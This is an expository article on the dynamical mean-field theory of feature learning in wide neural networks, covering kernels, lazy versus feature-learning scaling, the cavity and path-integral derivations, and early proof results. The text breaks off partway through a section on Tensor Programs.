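# Dynamical mean-field theory of feature learning in neural networks: training dynamics, solvable cases and Monte Carlo sampling

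## Wide neural networks, kernels and feature learning

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) is a method from statistical physics for following a large number of randomly coupled variables through time. In machine learning, it describes how a neural network changes during training when its layers contain many neurons. DMFT tracks one random process per layer, which represents a typical neuron, and a set of kernels, which are tables of how similarly the network responds to any two inputs. This is far less than tracking every weight, since a network with a few thousand neurons per layer has millions of weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, worked out this description for deep networks whose internal responses change as they learn.

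### A network with four hidden neurons

Take a network that reads a single number x, passes it through one hidden layer of N = 4 neurons, and returns a single number f. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its own weight, which gives its preactivation h, and then applies an activation function φ. Let φ be the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the four activations, divided by a constant:

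f = (w₁φ(h₁) + w₂φ(h₂) + w₃φ(h₃) + w₄φ(h₄)) / (γ√N)

For now, let the output scale γ be 2, so the divisor is 4. Suppose the first-layer weights are 1, −1, 2, −2 and the output weights are 1, 1, −1, 2. For x = 1 the preactivations are 1, −1, 2, −2, the activations are 1, 0, 2, 0, and the output is (1 − 2)/4 = −0.25.

Training the network requires knowing how the output responds to each neuron, which backpropagation computes with signals that run from the output back towards the input. The signal that reaches a hidden neuron from above is its pre-gradient z, which in this small network is the neuron's output weight. Multiplying z by the slope of φ at the preactivation h gives the gradient field g. The slope is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, so g = (1, 0, −1, 0). Neurons two and four are off, so a small change in their preactivations would not change the output.

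A deeper network repeats the pattern. With Wˡ for the weight matrix between hidden layers l and l+1,

hˡ⁺¹ = Wˡφ(hˡ)/√N and zˡ = (Wˡ)ᵀgˡ⁺¹/√N.

The first layer divides by √D instead, where D is the number of input coordinates. Every weight starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The backward pass uses the transpose of the same matrix as the forward pass, and this reuse causes much of the difficulty of the theory.

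### From kernels to predictions

Each hidden layer has two kernels. The feature kernel Φ averages products of activations over the layer's neurons, and the gradient kernel G does the same with gradient fields:

Φ(x, x′; t, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x, t)) φ(hᵢ(x′, s))

G(x, x′; t, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(x, t) gᵢ(x′, s)

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and t and s are two training times. In the four-neuron network at the start of training, Φ(1, 1) = (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 and G(1, 1) = (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The input −1 activates exactly the neurons that are inactive for the input 1, so both kernels are zero between 1 and −1.

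These two quantities determine how the predictions move. Let the weights follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By the chain rule, the prediction on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x′; t) Δ(x′, t),

where the sum runs over the training examples x′. The error signal Δ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction; for a loss of ½(y − f)², it is the gap y − f between target and prediction. The kernel K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Apart from a factor for the learning rate, it is the inner product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one gradient at x and the other at x′.

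The gradient for a single weight is a product of two signals, the activation that enters the weight from below and the gradient field that arrives from above. The gradient for a whole weight matrix is therefore an outer product of two vectors, and the inner product of two outer products splits into a product of two inner products. Each matrix contributes one G times one Φ. For a network with L hidden layers,

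K(x, x′; t) = Σ Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′; t, t) Φˡ(x, x′; t, t), summed from l = 0 to L.

At the ends of the sum, Φ⁰ is the similarity of the raw inputs, x·x′/D, and Gᴸ⁺¹ is 1.

In the example, K(1, 1) = 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. If the target for x = 1 is 1, the gap is 1.25, and the output initially rises at 1.75 × 1.25 ≈ 2.2 per unit of time. Since K(1, −1) = 0, training on x = 1 does not initially change the prediction for x = −1. K(1, 2) is 3.5, twice K(1, 1), because the network has no bias terms and doubling the input therefore doubles the output.

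The formula holds at any width and also applies to inputs outside the training set. Knowing K throughout training would be enough to compute every prediction, but K depends on the weights, which change during training.

### What width does

Another random draw of the eight weights would have given quite different kernels. Averaged over draws, Φ(1, 1) is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.12/√N. This is 0.56 for four neurons, which is larger than the average, and 0.011 for ten thousand. G(1, 1) has the same mean and standard deviation, so at that width K(1, 1) starts within a few hundredths of 1 for almost any draw.

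Each preactivation in a deeper layer is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, prove that, at the start of training, the feature kernels converge to fixed values as the width grows, and the preactivations of different neurons in a layer become independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. This distribution, whose covariance is the feature kernel of the layer below, describes every neuron in the layer.

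The preactivation of one such neuron, as a function of the input, is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its mean at each point and its covariance between each pair of points therefore determine its distribution. A computer can sample the process at chosen points by computing their covariance matrix and drawing one Gaussian vector with that mean and covariance. In DMFT, each point is an input paired with a training time, so one draw gives a whole history over training.

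DMFT also uses Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average by drawing many random examples and averaging over them. For example, one can estimate the infinite-width value of Φ(1, 1) by drawing many Gaussian numbers h and averaging h² over the draws, counting zero whenever h is not positive. The estimate approaches 0.5, with an error of about 1.12/√S after S draws, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many draws. Symmetry gives 0.5 directly here, so sampling is unnecessary, but there is usually no such shortcut for a nonlinear network in the middle of training.

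### Lazy training

In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler gave the first theory of training at infinite width. They showed that, under the usual scaling of the time, training an infinitely wide network is the same as gradient descent with a fixed kernel K. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare this regime to linear response in physics, where a system reacts to a push without reorganising.

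The output f is the weighted sum of activations divided by γ√N, so raising f by one unit means raising the sum by γ√N. If all N neurons shift by δ in the helpful direction, the sum rises by about Nδ, so each neuron has to move by only about γ/√N. Under the usual scaling, γ = 1, this shift is about 0.01 for ten thousand neurons and goes to zero as N grows. In the limit, the prediction still changes by the full amount because the many tiny shifts add up, while the activations, and with them Φ, G and K, keep the values set by the random initial weights.

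This is lazy training. Because K is constant, the equation for the predictions is linear for squared error and can be solved exactly. In the very wide version of the example, with K(1, 1) = 1, the error on a single training example decays as e⁻ᵗ. However, the network behaves like a linear model on random features fixed before training, so the theory leaves out whatever practical networks gain by adapting their internal representations.

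### The output scale and feature learning

Since each neuron has to move by about γ/√N, the remedy is to let γ grow with the width. Bordelon and Pehlevan set

γ = γ₀√N

and hold γ₀ fixed as N goes to infinity. Each neuron then has to move by an amount of order γ₀ at every width. They also set the learning rate to γ². Dividing the output by γ makes its gradient γ times smaller, and the gradient counts twice in the speed of the prediction, once when it moves the weights and once when the moved weights change the output. A learning rate of γ² cancels both factors, and the predictions start out at a speed that does not depend on γ for a given error.

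The four-neuron network has γ = 2 = √N, so γ₀ = 1 and the learning rate is 4. Its preactivations on x = 1 change at the rate γ₀·Δ·g. With the gap of 1.25, the first rises at 1.25 per unit of time, the third falls at the same speed, and the other two do not change. If γ₀ is 0.01 and the gap is the same, the output moves just as fast, but the preactivations move a hundred times more slowly. The number γ₀ therefore sets how much the preactivations change for a given change in the output. At γ₀ = 0 the kernels never move and training is lazy. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that for small γ₀ the kernels move by an amount proportional to γ₀². For larger values, training changes them substantially.

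Feature learning is training in which the kernels change with the task. In one experiment on synthetic data with class labels, the kernels of a network with three hidden layers developed blocks because the network had come to represent inputs from the same class similarly.

Pehlevan and Bordelon set γ = γ₀Nᵈ and require that preactivations start at order one and that both predictions and features change in a finite time. Only d = ½ meets all three requirements. A smaller exponent gives a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit (d = 0 is the usual NTK scaling), and a larger one would make the features move ever faster as the network widens. With d = ½, the initial output shrinks like 1/√N, so an infinitely wide network initially predicts zero.

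The powers of N can still be divided in different ways among the initial weights, their multipliers and the learning rate. One choice is the maximal update parameterization (µP) of Greg Yang and Edward Hu, in which the learning rate does not grow with the width. It has become well known because it lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. Yang and Hu derived its infinite-width limit using a different formalism, Tensor Programs, and Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the features evolve identically in the two descriptions when γ₀ = 1. This agreement is a good reason to trust the dynamical mean-field derivation, which is not fully rigorous.

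Mathematicians had already described feature learning in networks with one hidden layer in 2018, by treating the neurons as particles and writing a differential equation for their density. Huang and Deng note that such descriptions can become increasingly complex in deep networks. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, adds that the standard scalings for these descriptions make signals or gradients vanish in deep architectures. Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid this by dividing by √N between hidden layers and applying the extra factor only at the output. DMFT also tracks the histories of h and z instead of the density of the weights.

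### Where the method came from

DMFT grew out of the study of spin glasses, magnets whose atomic moments interact with random strengths, some favouring alignment and others opposing it. Physicists including Paul Martin, Cirano De Dominicis, Haim Sompolinsky and Annette Zippelius developed the tools in the 1970s and early 1980s. Cugliandolo (2023), in *Recent Applications of Dynamical Mean-Field Methods*, describes two ways to use them when every variable interacts with every other. One is to write equations for a correlation function, which compares the system with itself at two times, and a response function, which measures how a small push at one time affects the system later. The other is to write an equation for a single variable subject to a random force and a memory of its own past, where averages over that same variable determine the memory and the statistics of the force.

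In 1988 Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers applied the approach to chaos in random recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another. The tutorial by Zou and Huang (2023), *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks*, starts with the simpler case of independent connections, where the equations for N neurons reduce to an equation for one neuron driven by Gaussian noise. When the connection from neuron i to neuron j is correlated with the one from j to i, the central limit argument no longer holds. A neuron's signal returns to it through the neurons it connects to, so the single-neuron equation needs a memory term. The same thing happens when a feedforward network is trained by backpropagation, which sends signals back through the weights used in the forward pass.

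Researchers later applied dynamical mean-field theory to learning, starting with simple models such as the perceptron (a single artificial neuron) in 2018 and stochastic gradient descent on a classification task in 2020. In those models the randomness came from the data, whereas in Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory the data are fixed and the randomness comes from the initial weights.

In solid-state physics, dynamical mean-field theory is also the name of a quantum theory of strongly interacting electrons in crystals. That theory replaces the crystal with one site that exchanges electrons with a surrounding bath, and adjusts the bath until the site behaves like all the others. Cugliandolo notes the similarity between the two theories, which both describe one representative unit in a self-consistent environment. Their equations differ, however, and results about electrons do not carry over to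 the training of networks.

### The cost of the limit

The theory of an infinitely wide network tracks kernels over the course of training instead of individual weights. With P training examples and T time steps, each kernel is a PT × PT matrix. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that solving their full theory takes memory of order P²T² and computing time of order P³T³, compared with time of order PN²T to train a network of width N. By their estimate, the theory takes less computation only when N is much larger than PT. For 100 examples and 1,000 steps, a single kernel has ten billion entries, or 80 gigabytes in double precision.

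Spin-glass physicists face the same growth with time. *DYNAMITE* (Lang, Citro and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that thins out the stored past, and its running time eventually grows only in proportion to the time simulated. In its test case, however, the memory terms are explicit formulas in the correlation and response functions. Deep nonlinear networks generally have no such formulas, and the averages that determine their kernels have to come from Monte Carlo sampling. The theory's practical use therefore depends on when the infinite-width dynamics can be computed and how much computation that takes.

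## From gradient descent to a random process for one neuron

Bordelon and Pehlevan remove the trained weights from the description of training. They write each weight matrix as its random initial value plus its gradient descent updates, then average over the initial values. The first step is exact at any width, but the averaging gives a simple answer only when the layers are very wide, because the network then trains in nearly the same way for almost every draw of the initial weights.

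### Weights as a sum of past updates

Under gradient flow with learning rate γ², the matrix between hidden layers l and l+1 changes at the rate

dWˡ/dt = (γ₀/√N) Σ Δ(x′, t) gˡ⁺¹(x′, t) φ(hˡ(x′, t))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples x′. Each example contributes its error times the outer product of the gradient fields above the matrix and the activations below it. Integrating from the start of training gives

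Wˡ(t) = Wˡ(0) + (γ₀/√N) ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Δ(x′, s) gˡ⁺¹(x′, s) φ(hˡ(x′, s))ᵀ.

To obtain the preactivations of layer l+1 on an input x, one multiplies this matrix by the current activations φ(hˡ(x, t)) and divides by √N. The stored activations from time s then meet the current ones from time t. The sum of their products over the layer, divided by N, is the feature kernel Φˡ(x, x′; t, s), so

hˡ⁺¹(x, t) = χˡ⁺¹(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Δ(x′, s) Φˡ(x, x′; t, s) gˡ⁺¹(x′, s).

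The random part, χˡ⁺¹(x, t) = Wˡ(0)φ(hˡ(x, t))/√N, is the signal that the untrained matrix would pass on if it received today's activations. The same steps for the backward pass give

zˡ(x, t) = ξˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Δ(x′, s) Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′; t, s) φ(hˡ(x′, s)),

with the random part ξˡ(x, t) = Wˡ(0)ᵀgˡ⁺¹(x, t)/√N.

The integral in the equation for h adds up the effects of past gradient updates on a neuron. Suppose that at time s the prediction on example x′ was too low, so Δ is positive, and a larger response from the neuron would have raised the prediction, so g is positive. Gradient descent then increased the neuron's response to x′, and also its response to x in proportion to how similarly the layer below represents the two inputs.

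A single weight moves by only about γ₀/√N during training, which for ten thousand neurons and γ₀ = 1 is about one percent of its typical initial size. The learned part of h is still of the same order as the random part. The random part is a sum of N terms of size 1/√N with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of order one. The terms in the learned part are smaller, of size 1/N, but all N of them have the same sign, so their sum is also of order one.

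According to Pehlevan and Bordelon, this rewriting is meant to give equations that depend on the weights at initialization but not on their later values. The initial weights now enter only through χ and ξ, and the rest of the derivation is about the statistics of those two fields.

### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, the random parts stay constant. The first matrix acts on the raw inputs, which do not change during training, so χ(x) = W⁰(0)x/√D. The backward random part ξ is the neuron's initial output weight. For each neuron, the values χ(x) are jointly Gaussian with covariance x·x′/D, and ξ is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1, because it comes from a different set of weights. Differentiating the two integral equations gives

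dh(x, t)/dt = γ₀ Σ Δ(x′, t) (x·x′/D) φ′(h(x′, t)) z(t)

dz(t)/dt = γ₀ Σ Δ(x′, t) φ(h(x′, t)).

Here z is just the neuron's current output weight and needs no input label.

The neurons affect one another only through the errors Δ. In a finite network the errors depend on all the neurons and differ a little from one initialization to the next. At infinite width the kernels are averages over infinitely many neurons and stop fluctuating, and so do the errors. Each neuron then follows its own path from its own random starting point under errors that are the same for all. The description closes with

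Φ(x, x′; t) = ⟨φ(h(x, t)) φ(h(x′, t))⟩

G(x, x′; t) = ⟨z(t)² φ′(h(x, t)) φ′(h(x′, t))⟩

df(x, t)/dt = Σ (Φ(x, x′; t) + G(x, x′; t) x·x′/D) Δ(x′, t),

where the angle brackets denote an average over the random starting point. The errors move the neurons, the neurons determine the kernels, and the kernels determine how the errors shrink. This circular dependence is what "self-consistent" means in the name of the theory. Since only kernels at equal times appear, one can solve the equations by stepping forward in time.

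The example from the previous section can be worked out by hand. Take rectifier neurons, a single training input x = 1 with target 1, and γ₀ = 1. A neuron starts from two independent standard Gaussian numbers, h₀ and z₀. While it is on, h grows at the rate Δz and z at the rate Δh, so

h = h₀ cosh τ + z₀ sinh τ and z = z₀ cosh τ + h₀ sinh τ,

where τ is the error accumulated up to that moment. A neuron that starts with a negative h is off and never moves. One that starts on but with a sufficiently negative output weight drifts down until h reaches zero, and then stays off.

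Averaging over the two Gaussian numbers shows that the output reaches its target when τ is about 0.76. By then Φ(1, 1) has grown from 0.5 to about 1.15 and G(1, 1) from 0.5 to about 1.01, while the share of neurons that are on has fallen from 50 to about 41 percent. The neural tangent kernel K(1, 1) has therefore risen from 1 to about 2.16. It would have stayed at 1 in the lazy limit, so feature learning more than doubles the speed at which the last of the error disappears.

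One can also follow the joint density of h and z over all neurons instead of individual paths. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equation for this density has drift but no diffusion, because each neuron moves deterministically from its starting point. It corresponds to the density equations that mathematicians derived for such networks in 2018.

### One matrix, two directions

With two or more hidden layers, the field χˡ⁺¹ changes during training because the activations that the fixed matrix Wˡ(0) acts on change. If those activations were independent of Wˡ(0), χˡ⁺¹ would be a Gaussian process with covariance Φˡ(x, x′; t, s) between input x at time t and input x′ at time s.

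The independence holds at the start of training and then breaks down. The backward pass sends signals to layer l through the transpose of Wˡ(0). Those signals determine how the weights below layer l change, which alters the activations of layer l. The activations therefore depend on Wˡ(0) when they next pass through it, and the central limit theorem does not cover the resulting sums.

### Adding one neuron

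Physicists have an intuitive way to handle such feedback, the cavity method. One adds a single new variable to a large system, works out how it disturbs the others, and follows the disturbance back to the new variable. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, demonstrate the method on N variables that interact through a symmetric random matrix:

dh/dt = −Mh/√N + j(t).

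The entries of M are Gaussian with variance 1, and j(t) is an external push used to define responses. Because M is symmetric, the coupling through which variable i influences variable k also lets k influence i. This symmetry plays the role that the reuse of weights plays in backpropagation.

Add a variable h₀ with new random couplings a₁, …, a_N to the others. Each old variable k now feels an extra push of −a_k h₀(t)/√N. The push is weak, so the old variables respond to it linearly, and hᵢ(t) shifts by

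−(1/√N) ∫ dt′ Σₖ Rᵢₖ(t, t′) aₖ h₀(t′),

where Rᵢₖ(t, t′) is the change in hᵢ at time t per unit of push on hₖ at the earlier time t′. The new variable in turn feels the sum of −aᵢhᵢ(t)/√N over all i, and this sum has two parts.

The part that contains the undisturbed values of hᵢ is random noise. Those values do not depend on the new couplings, so the central limit theorem applies, and the noise u(t) is a Gaussian process with covariance C(t, t′) = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(t)hᵢ(t′). The part that contains the shifts is the feedback, and in it each coupling appears twice, in products aᵢaₖ. Products with i ≠ k have random signs and average out. Products with i = k are squares, whose average is 1. The feedback therefore depends only on the average response of a variable to a push on itself, R(t, t′) = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢᵢ(t, t′), and the new variable obeys

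dh₀/dt = u(t) + ∫ R(t, t′) h₀(t′) dt′ + j₀(t), with the integral over all t′ before t.

The new variable is no different from the old ones, so every variable obeys this equation, and C and R are averages over the process they define.

The tutorial checks the result against a classical theorem, Wigner's semicircle law. Differentiating the equation with respect to the push gives a closed equation for R. Since R(t, t′) is also the average of exp(−λ(t − t′)) over the eigenvalues λ of M/√N, the solution determines the eigenvalue distribution. The distribution has density √(4 − λ²)/(2π) between −2 and 2, as the law predicts, and it matches the eigenvalues of a random matrix with 8,000 rows.

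If the coupling from i to k were independent of the coupling from k to i, each square would become a product of two independent numbers with average zero, and the feedback would vanish. *Dynamical Mean Field Theory, Random Matrices and Learning in High Dimensions* (Bordelon, 2026) notes that Gaussian noise alone is then enough, as in the recurrent networks with independent connections described earlier.

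The same reasoning carries over to a deep network. Take neuron i in layer l+1, connected to neuron j in layer l by the initial weight Wᵢⱼ. In the backward pass at time s, neuron i adds Wᵢⱼgᵢ(s)/√N to the pre-gradient of neuron j. Pre-gradients steer learning, so at a later time t the activation of neuron j differs by this amount times its response. Neuron i then receives the changed activation through the same weight, again divided by √N. Summed over j, the squares of the weights average to 1, and neuron i is left with its own past gradient field times the average response of the layer below:

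χˡ⁺¹(x, t) = uˡ⁺¹(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Aˡ(x, x′; t, s) gˡ⁺¹(x′, s).

A second loop starts in the layer below. The activation of neuron j enters the preactivation of neuron i, changes the gradient field there, and returns through the same weight to the pre-gradient of neuron j:

ξˡ(x, t) = rˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ Bˡ(x, x′; t, s) φ(hˡ(x′, s)).

The fields u and r are Gaussian processes, and the kernels A and B are the response functions of the theory.

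### The full equations

Substituting these expressions into the equations for h and z gives the complete theory. For each hidden layer l from 1 to L, the single-neuron process starts from two independent Gaussian drives with mean zero and covariances

⟨uˡ(x, t) uˡ(x′, s)⟩ = Φˡ⁻¹(x, x′; t, s)

⟨rˡ(x, t) rˡ(x′, s)⟩ = Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′; t, s).

The drives determine the preactivation, the pre-gradient and the gradient field of a typical neuron:

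hˡ(x, t) = uˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ (Aˡ⁻¹(x, x′; t, s) + Δ(x′, s) Φˡ⁻¹(x, x′; t, s)) gˡ(x′, s)

zˡ(x, t) = rˡ(x, t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ (Bˡ(x, x′; t, s) + Δ(x′, s) Gˡ⁺¹(x, x′; t, s)) φ(hˡ(x′, s))

gˡ(x, t) = φ′(hˡ(x, t)) zˡ(x, t).

Averages over this process determine the kernels:

Φˡ(x, x′; t, s) = ⟨φ(hˡ(x, t)) φ(hˡ(x′, s))⟩

Gˡ(x, x′; t, s) = ⟨gˡ(x, t) gˡ(x′, s)⟩

Aˡ(x, x′; t, s) = (1/γ₀) ⟨δφ(hˡ(x, t)) / δrˡ(x′, s)⟩

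Bˡ(x, x′; t, s) = (1/γ₀) ⟨δgˡ⁺¹(x, t) / δuˡ⁺¹(x′, s)⟩.

At the two ends of the network, Φ⁰(x, x′; t, s) = x·x′/D, Gᴸ⁺¹ = 1, and A⁰ and Bᴸ are zero. The predictions follow from the chain-rule equation of the previous section:

df(x, t)/dt = Σ Δ(x′, t) (G¹Φ⁰ + G²Φ¹ + … + Gᴸ⁺¹Φᴸ), with every kernel taken at (x, x′; t, t).

All the sums over x′ run over the training examples.

The δ in the definitions of A and B is a functional derivative. It measures how much a small, brief nudge to the random drive at time s changes a quantity at time t, with everything else fixed. A is the average effect of a nudge in the backward drive on a later activation in the same layer, and B is the average effect of a nudge in the forward drive on a gradient field. Like Φ and G, each has a single numerical value for each pair of inputs and pair of times.

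Each layer interacts with its neighbours only through kernels. The process for layer l depends on Φ and A from the layer below, and on G and B from the layer above. Given these kernels, a typical neuron in layer l is statistically independent of every other neuron in the network. Its drives, u and r, are both Gaussian, but its preactivation generally is not, because the equations multiply signals that depend on u by signals that depend on r.

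The one-hidden-layer equations are a special case. The covariance of u¹ does not depend on time, so u¹ stays constant during training. The covariance of r¹ is 1 for every pair of inputs and times, so r¹ is the same random number for all of them, and A⁰ and B¹ are both zero. With two hidden layers, there is one weight matrix between hidden layers, so there is one pair of response functions, A¹ and B¹. A¹ appears only in the equation for the second layer's preactivations, and B¹ only in the equation for the first layer's pre-gradients. Setting γ₀ to zero removes the integrals and leaves h = u and z = r, which is the lazy limit.

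A two-layer example with linear neurons (φ(h) = h) shows that the response functions matter as much as the direct effect of learning. For small γ₀, a small change in r¹(x′, s) changes the later preactivation h¹(x, t) by γ₀Δ(x′, s)Φ⁰(x, x′) per unit. Dividing by γ₀ gives A¹ = Δ(x′, s)Φ⁰(x, x′). The direct term in the equation for the second layer is Δ(x′, s)Φ¹(x, x′; t, s), and for linear neurons Φ¹ starts out equal to Φ⁰, so the two terms in the bracket are equal. Treating the forward and backward matrices as independent would drop A¹ and miss half of the learned drive on the second layer.

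### The path-integral derivation

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the deep equations with a path integral, an integral over all the histories that the fields could follow. The derivation starts from a generating function for the random fields,

Z = ⟨exp(Σ ∫ dt (j·χ + v·ξ))⟩,

where the average runs over the initial weights, the sum covers layers and inputs, and j and v are auxiliary variables. Differentiating Z with respect to j and v and then setting both to zero gives every average and correlation of χ and ξ. The task is therefore to compute Z for large N.

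The fields depend on the initial weights in a complicated way, through the whole course of training. To untangle this, Bordelon and Pehlevan treat χ and ξ as free variables and enforce their definitions with delta functions, each written as an integral over an extra variable:

1 = ∫ dχ dχ̂/(2π)ᴺ exp(iχ̂·(χ − Wˡ(0)φ(hˡ)/√N)).

The definition of ξ gets the same treatment, with an extra variable ξ̂. Given χ and ξ, the equations from the start of this section determine h and g without any further reference to the initial weights. The weights then appear only linearly in the exponent, and the average over them is an elementary Gaussian integral. For a single weight W with coefficient c,

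⟨exp(−iWc)⟩ = exp(−c²/2).

The coefficient of Wᵢⱼ is a sum over inputs and times of two terms divided by √N, χ̂ᵢφ(hⱼ) from the forward pass and gᵢξ̂ⱼ from the backward pass. When we square this coefficient and sum over i and j, the square of the forward term contains the sum over neurons of φ(hⱼ)φ(hⱼ) at two inputs and two times, which is N times the feature kernel Φ. The square of the backward term similarly contains N times the gradient kernel G. The cross term contains the product φ(hⱼ)ξ̂ⱼ, whose average over neurons defines A. The cross term arises only because the same matrix appears in both passes; with two independent matrices, the averages would factorize and A and B would be zero.

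After this step, different neurons interact only through the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan make the kernels themselves variables of integration, again with delta functions, which introduces a conjugate variable for each of them (Φ̂ for Φ, Ĝ for G, and B for A). What remains of the integral splits into identical factors, one per neuron, and the whole expression takes the form

Z ∝ ∫ dΦ dΦ̂ dG dĜ dA dB exp(N·S)

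S = Σ ∫∫ dt ds (ΦΦ̂ + GĜ − AB) + ln 𝒵.

The function 𝒵 is a generating function for one typical neuron in each layer. The exponent S, which physicists call the action, does not grow with the width.

The factor N in the exponent makes the infinite-width limit tractable. In an ordinary integral of exp(N·S) with N = 10,000, a point where S is 0.01 below its maximum contributes only exp(−100) times as much as the maximum. For large N, almost the whole integral comes from close to a point where S is stationary, meaning that small changes in the kernels leave S unchanged to first order. The kernels of a very wide network therefore take definite values, and the conditions for a stationary point are the equations of the theory. Varying Φ̂ gives Φ = ⟨φ(h)φ(h)⟩ and varying Ĝ gives G = ⟨gg⟩, while varying Φ and G shows that Φ̂ and Ĝ are zero.

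The Gaussian drives can be derived from 𝒵, whose exponent contains a term quadratic in χ̂ with coefficients Φ. The exponential of this term equals an average over a Gaussian process u with covariance Φ. Integrating over χ̂ then sets χ equal to u plus the feedback term with A. The same steps for ξ̂ give r and the feedback term with B.

The remaining conditions give A as the correlation between the activation φ(h) and the drive r, divided by the covariance of r. Stein's lemma states that if r is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance σ², then ⟨F(r) r⟩ = σ²⟨F′(r)⟩ for any well-behaved function F. Applied to whole histories, the lemma turns the ratio for A into the average derivative ⟨δφ(h)/δr⟩. This is the response function that the cavity argument finds by following a disturbance around a loop. In the path integral, it comes from the cross term of a Gaussian average.

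### Two times and memory

The predictions depend only on kernels at equal times, yet the theory has to track Φ and G at every pair of times. With discrete training steps the reason is easy to see. After two steps on a single example, the preactivation of a neuron in layer l+1 is

h(2) = χ(2) + γ₀ (Δ(0)Φˡ(2, 0)g(0) + Δ(1)Φˡ(2, 1)g(1)).

The update at step 0 stored layer l's activations in the weights. Its effect at step 2 depends on how similar the layer's current activations are to the stored ones, and Φˡ(2, 0) measures this similarity. If the representation has changed so much that Φˡ(2, 0) is close to zero, the update has almost no effect on the output at step 2, although it is still in the weights.

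Describing the drives also requires two times. The process u comes from one fixed random matrix acting on changing activations, so its values at different times are correlated. If the activations of the layer below stay the same between s and t, so does u. All of the randomness is in the initial weights, unlike thermal noise, which adds a new random kick at every step. As the network's activations change, u depends on different parts of that initial randomness.

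In the full network, the current weights are enough to compute the next step of gradient descent. In the equation for one neuron, however, h at time t depends on the neuron's own g at all earlier times. Bordelon describes such memory as a consequence of reducing a large system to a single site, because the memory must account for all the couplings that the reduced equation leaves out.

In a deep network, part of a neuron's memory comes from past gradient descent updates to the weight matrices just below it (the terms with ΔΦ) and just above it (the terms with ΔG). The rest comes from loops through neighbouring layers, which A and B describe. A(x, x′; t, s) is proportional to the error Δ(x′, s), because a backward signal can change later activations only through weight updates, and an example that the network already fits produces no update. In the cavity example, by contrast, the symmetric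 random matrix lets variables feed back on one another without any learning.

Yang and Hu's Tensor Programs formalism gives the same division of each field into a Gaussian part, a feedback part and a sum over past updates.

### What the derivation assumes

Bordelon and Pehlevan take the width to infinity while the number of training examples P and the training time t stay fixed. The order of limits matters because a kernel in a network of width N differs from its infinite-width limit by order 1/√N. When P is comparable to N, many of these small deviations can combine into an effect that does not vanish as N grows. In a network of any width, a deviation that grows exponentially at rate c during training reaches order one after a time of about log(N)/(2c). In their 2022 paper, they list P proportional to N and a number of steps proportional to log N as regimes where the theory may fail.

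The limits of large N and long times need not commute either. Bordelon points out in his lecture notes that, in some spin-glass models, taking the system size to infinity before the time gives a state that differs from thermal equilibrium. For networks trained with added noise and weight decay, Bordelon and Pehlevan leave open how the two orders of limits are related.

The theory applies to any fixed training set, because the training inputs enter the equations only through their inner products x·x′/D and the targets only through the errors. Its predictions are specific to that set, so statements about typical data require a further average over random examples.

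Other assumptions simplify the algebra. The basic version has Gaussian initial weights, equal widths in all hidden layers, a smooth activation function and gradient flow on the full training set. Bordelon and Pehlevan also write the theory for discrete gradient steps, where the integrals over s become sums. The chain-rule equation for the predictions is then no longer exact, because the kernel changes within a step. They compute the output directly from the last layer instead:

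f(x, t) = Σ Φᴸ(x, x′; t, s) Δ(x′, s) + Σ Aᴸ(x, x′; t, s), with both sums over earlier steps s and training examples x′.

Another response function, Aᴸ, appears here because the initial output weights affect both the backward pass and the output. Bordelon and Pehlevan did not check that this version approaches the continuous-time theory as the step size shrinks.

The least secure step is approximating the integral by its stationary point. The exponent is complex and the integral runs over functions of two times, so the comparison with an ordinary integral dominated by the maximum of its integrand is only an analogy. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation is heuristic. It assumes that one stationary point dominates and that fluctuations around it vanish as the width grows.

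## What has been proved about the infinite-width limit

Bordelon and Pehlevan's path-integral argument assumes that the kernels of a very wide network settle to fixed values, and then derives the equations for those values. A proof has to justify this assumption by showing that averages over neurons converge as the width grows, and that the errors stay small as they pass from one layer and one training step to the next. It also has to show that the equations have exactly one solution.

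Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved convergence to an infinite-width limit for gradient descent in discrete steps. Existence and uniqueness of the limiting dynamics are easy to show in discrete time, because every quantity at step t follows from quantities computed before it, so the limit can be built up operation by operation. In continuous time, one has to prove that the limiting differential equations have a unique solution.

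### Training as a list of operations

Yang and Hu write an entire training run as a list of elementary operations, called a Tensor Program, that starts from the initial weights and the training data. Each operation either multiplies a vector by an initial Gaussian matrix W or its transpose, applies a function to corresponding entries of one or more vectors, or averages such a function over the N entries. Here the entries of W have variance 1/N, so W already includes the factor 1/√N from the earlier equations.

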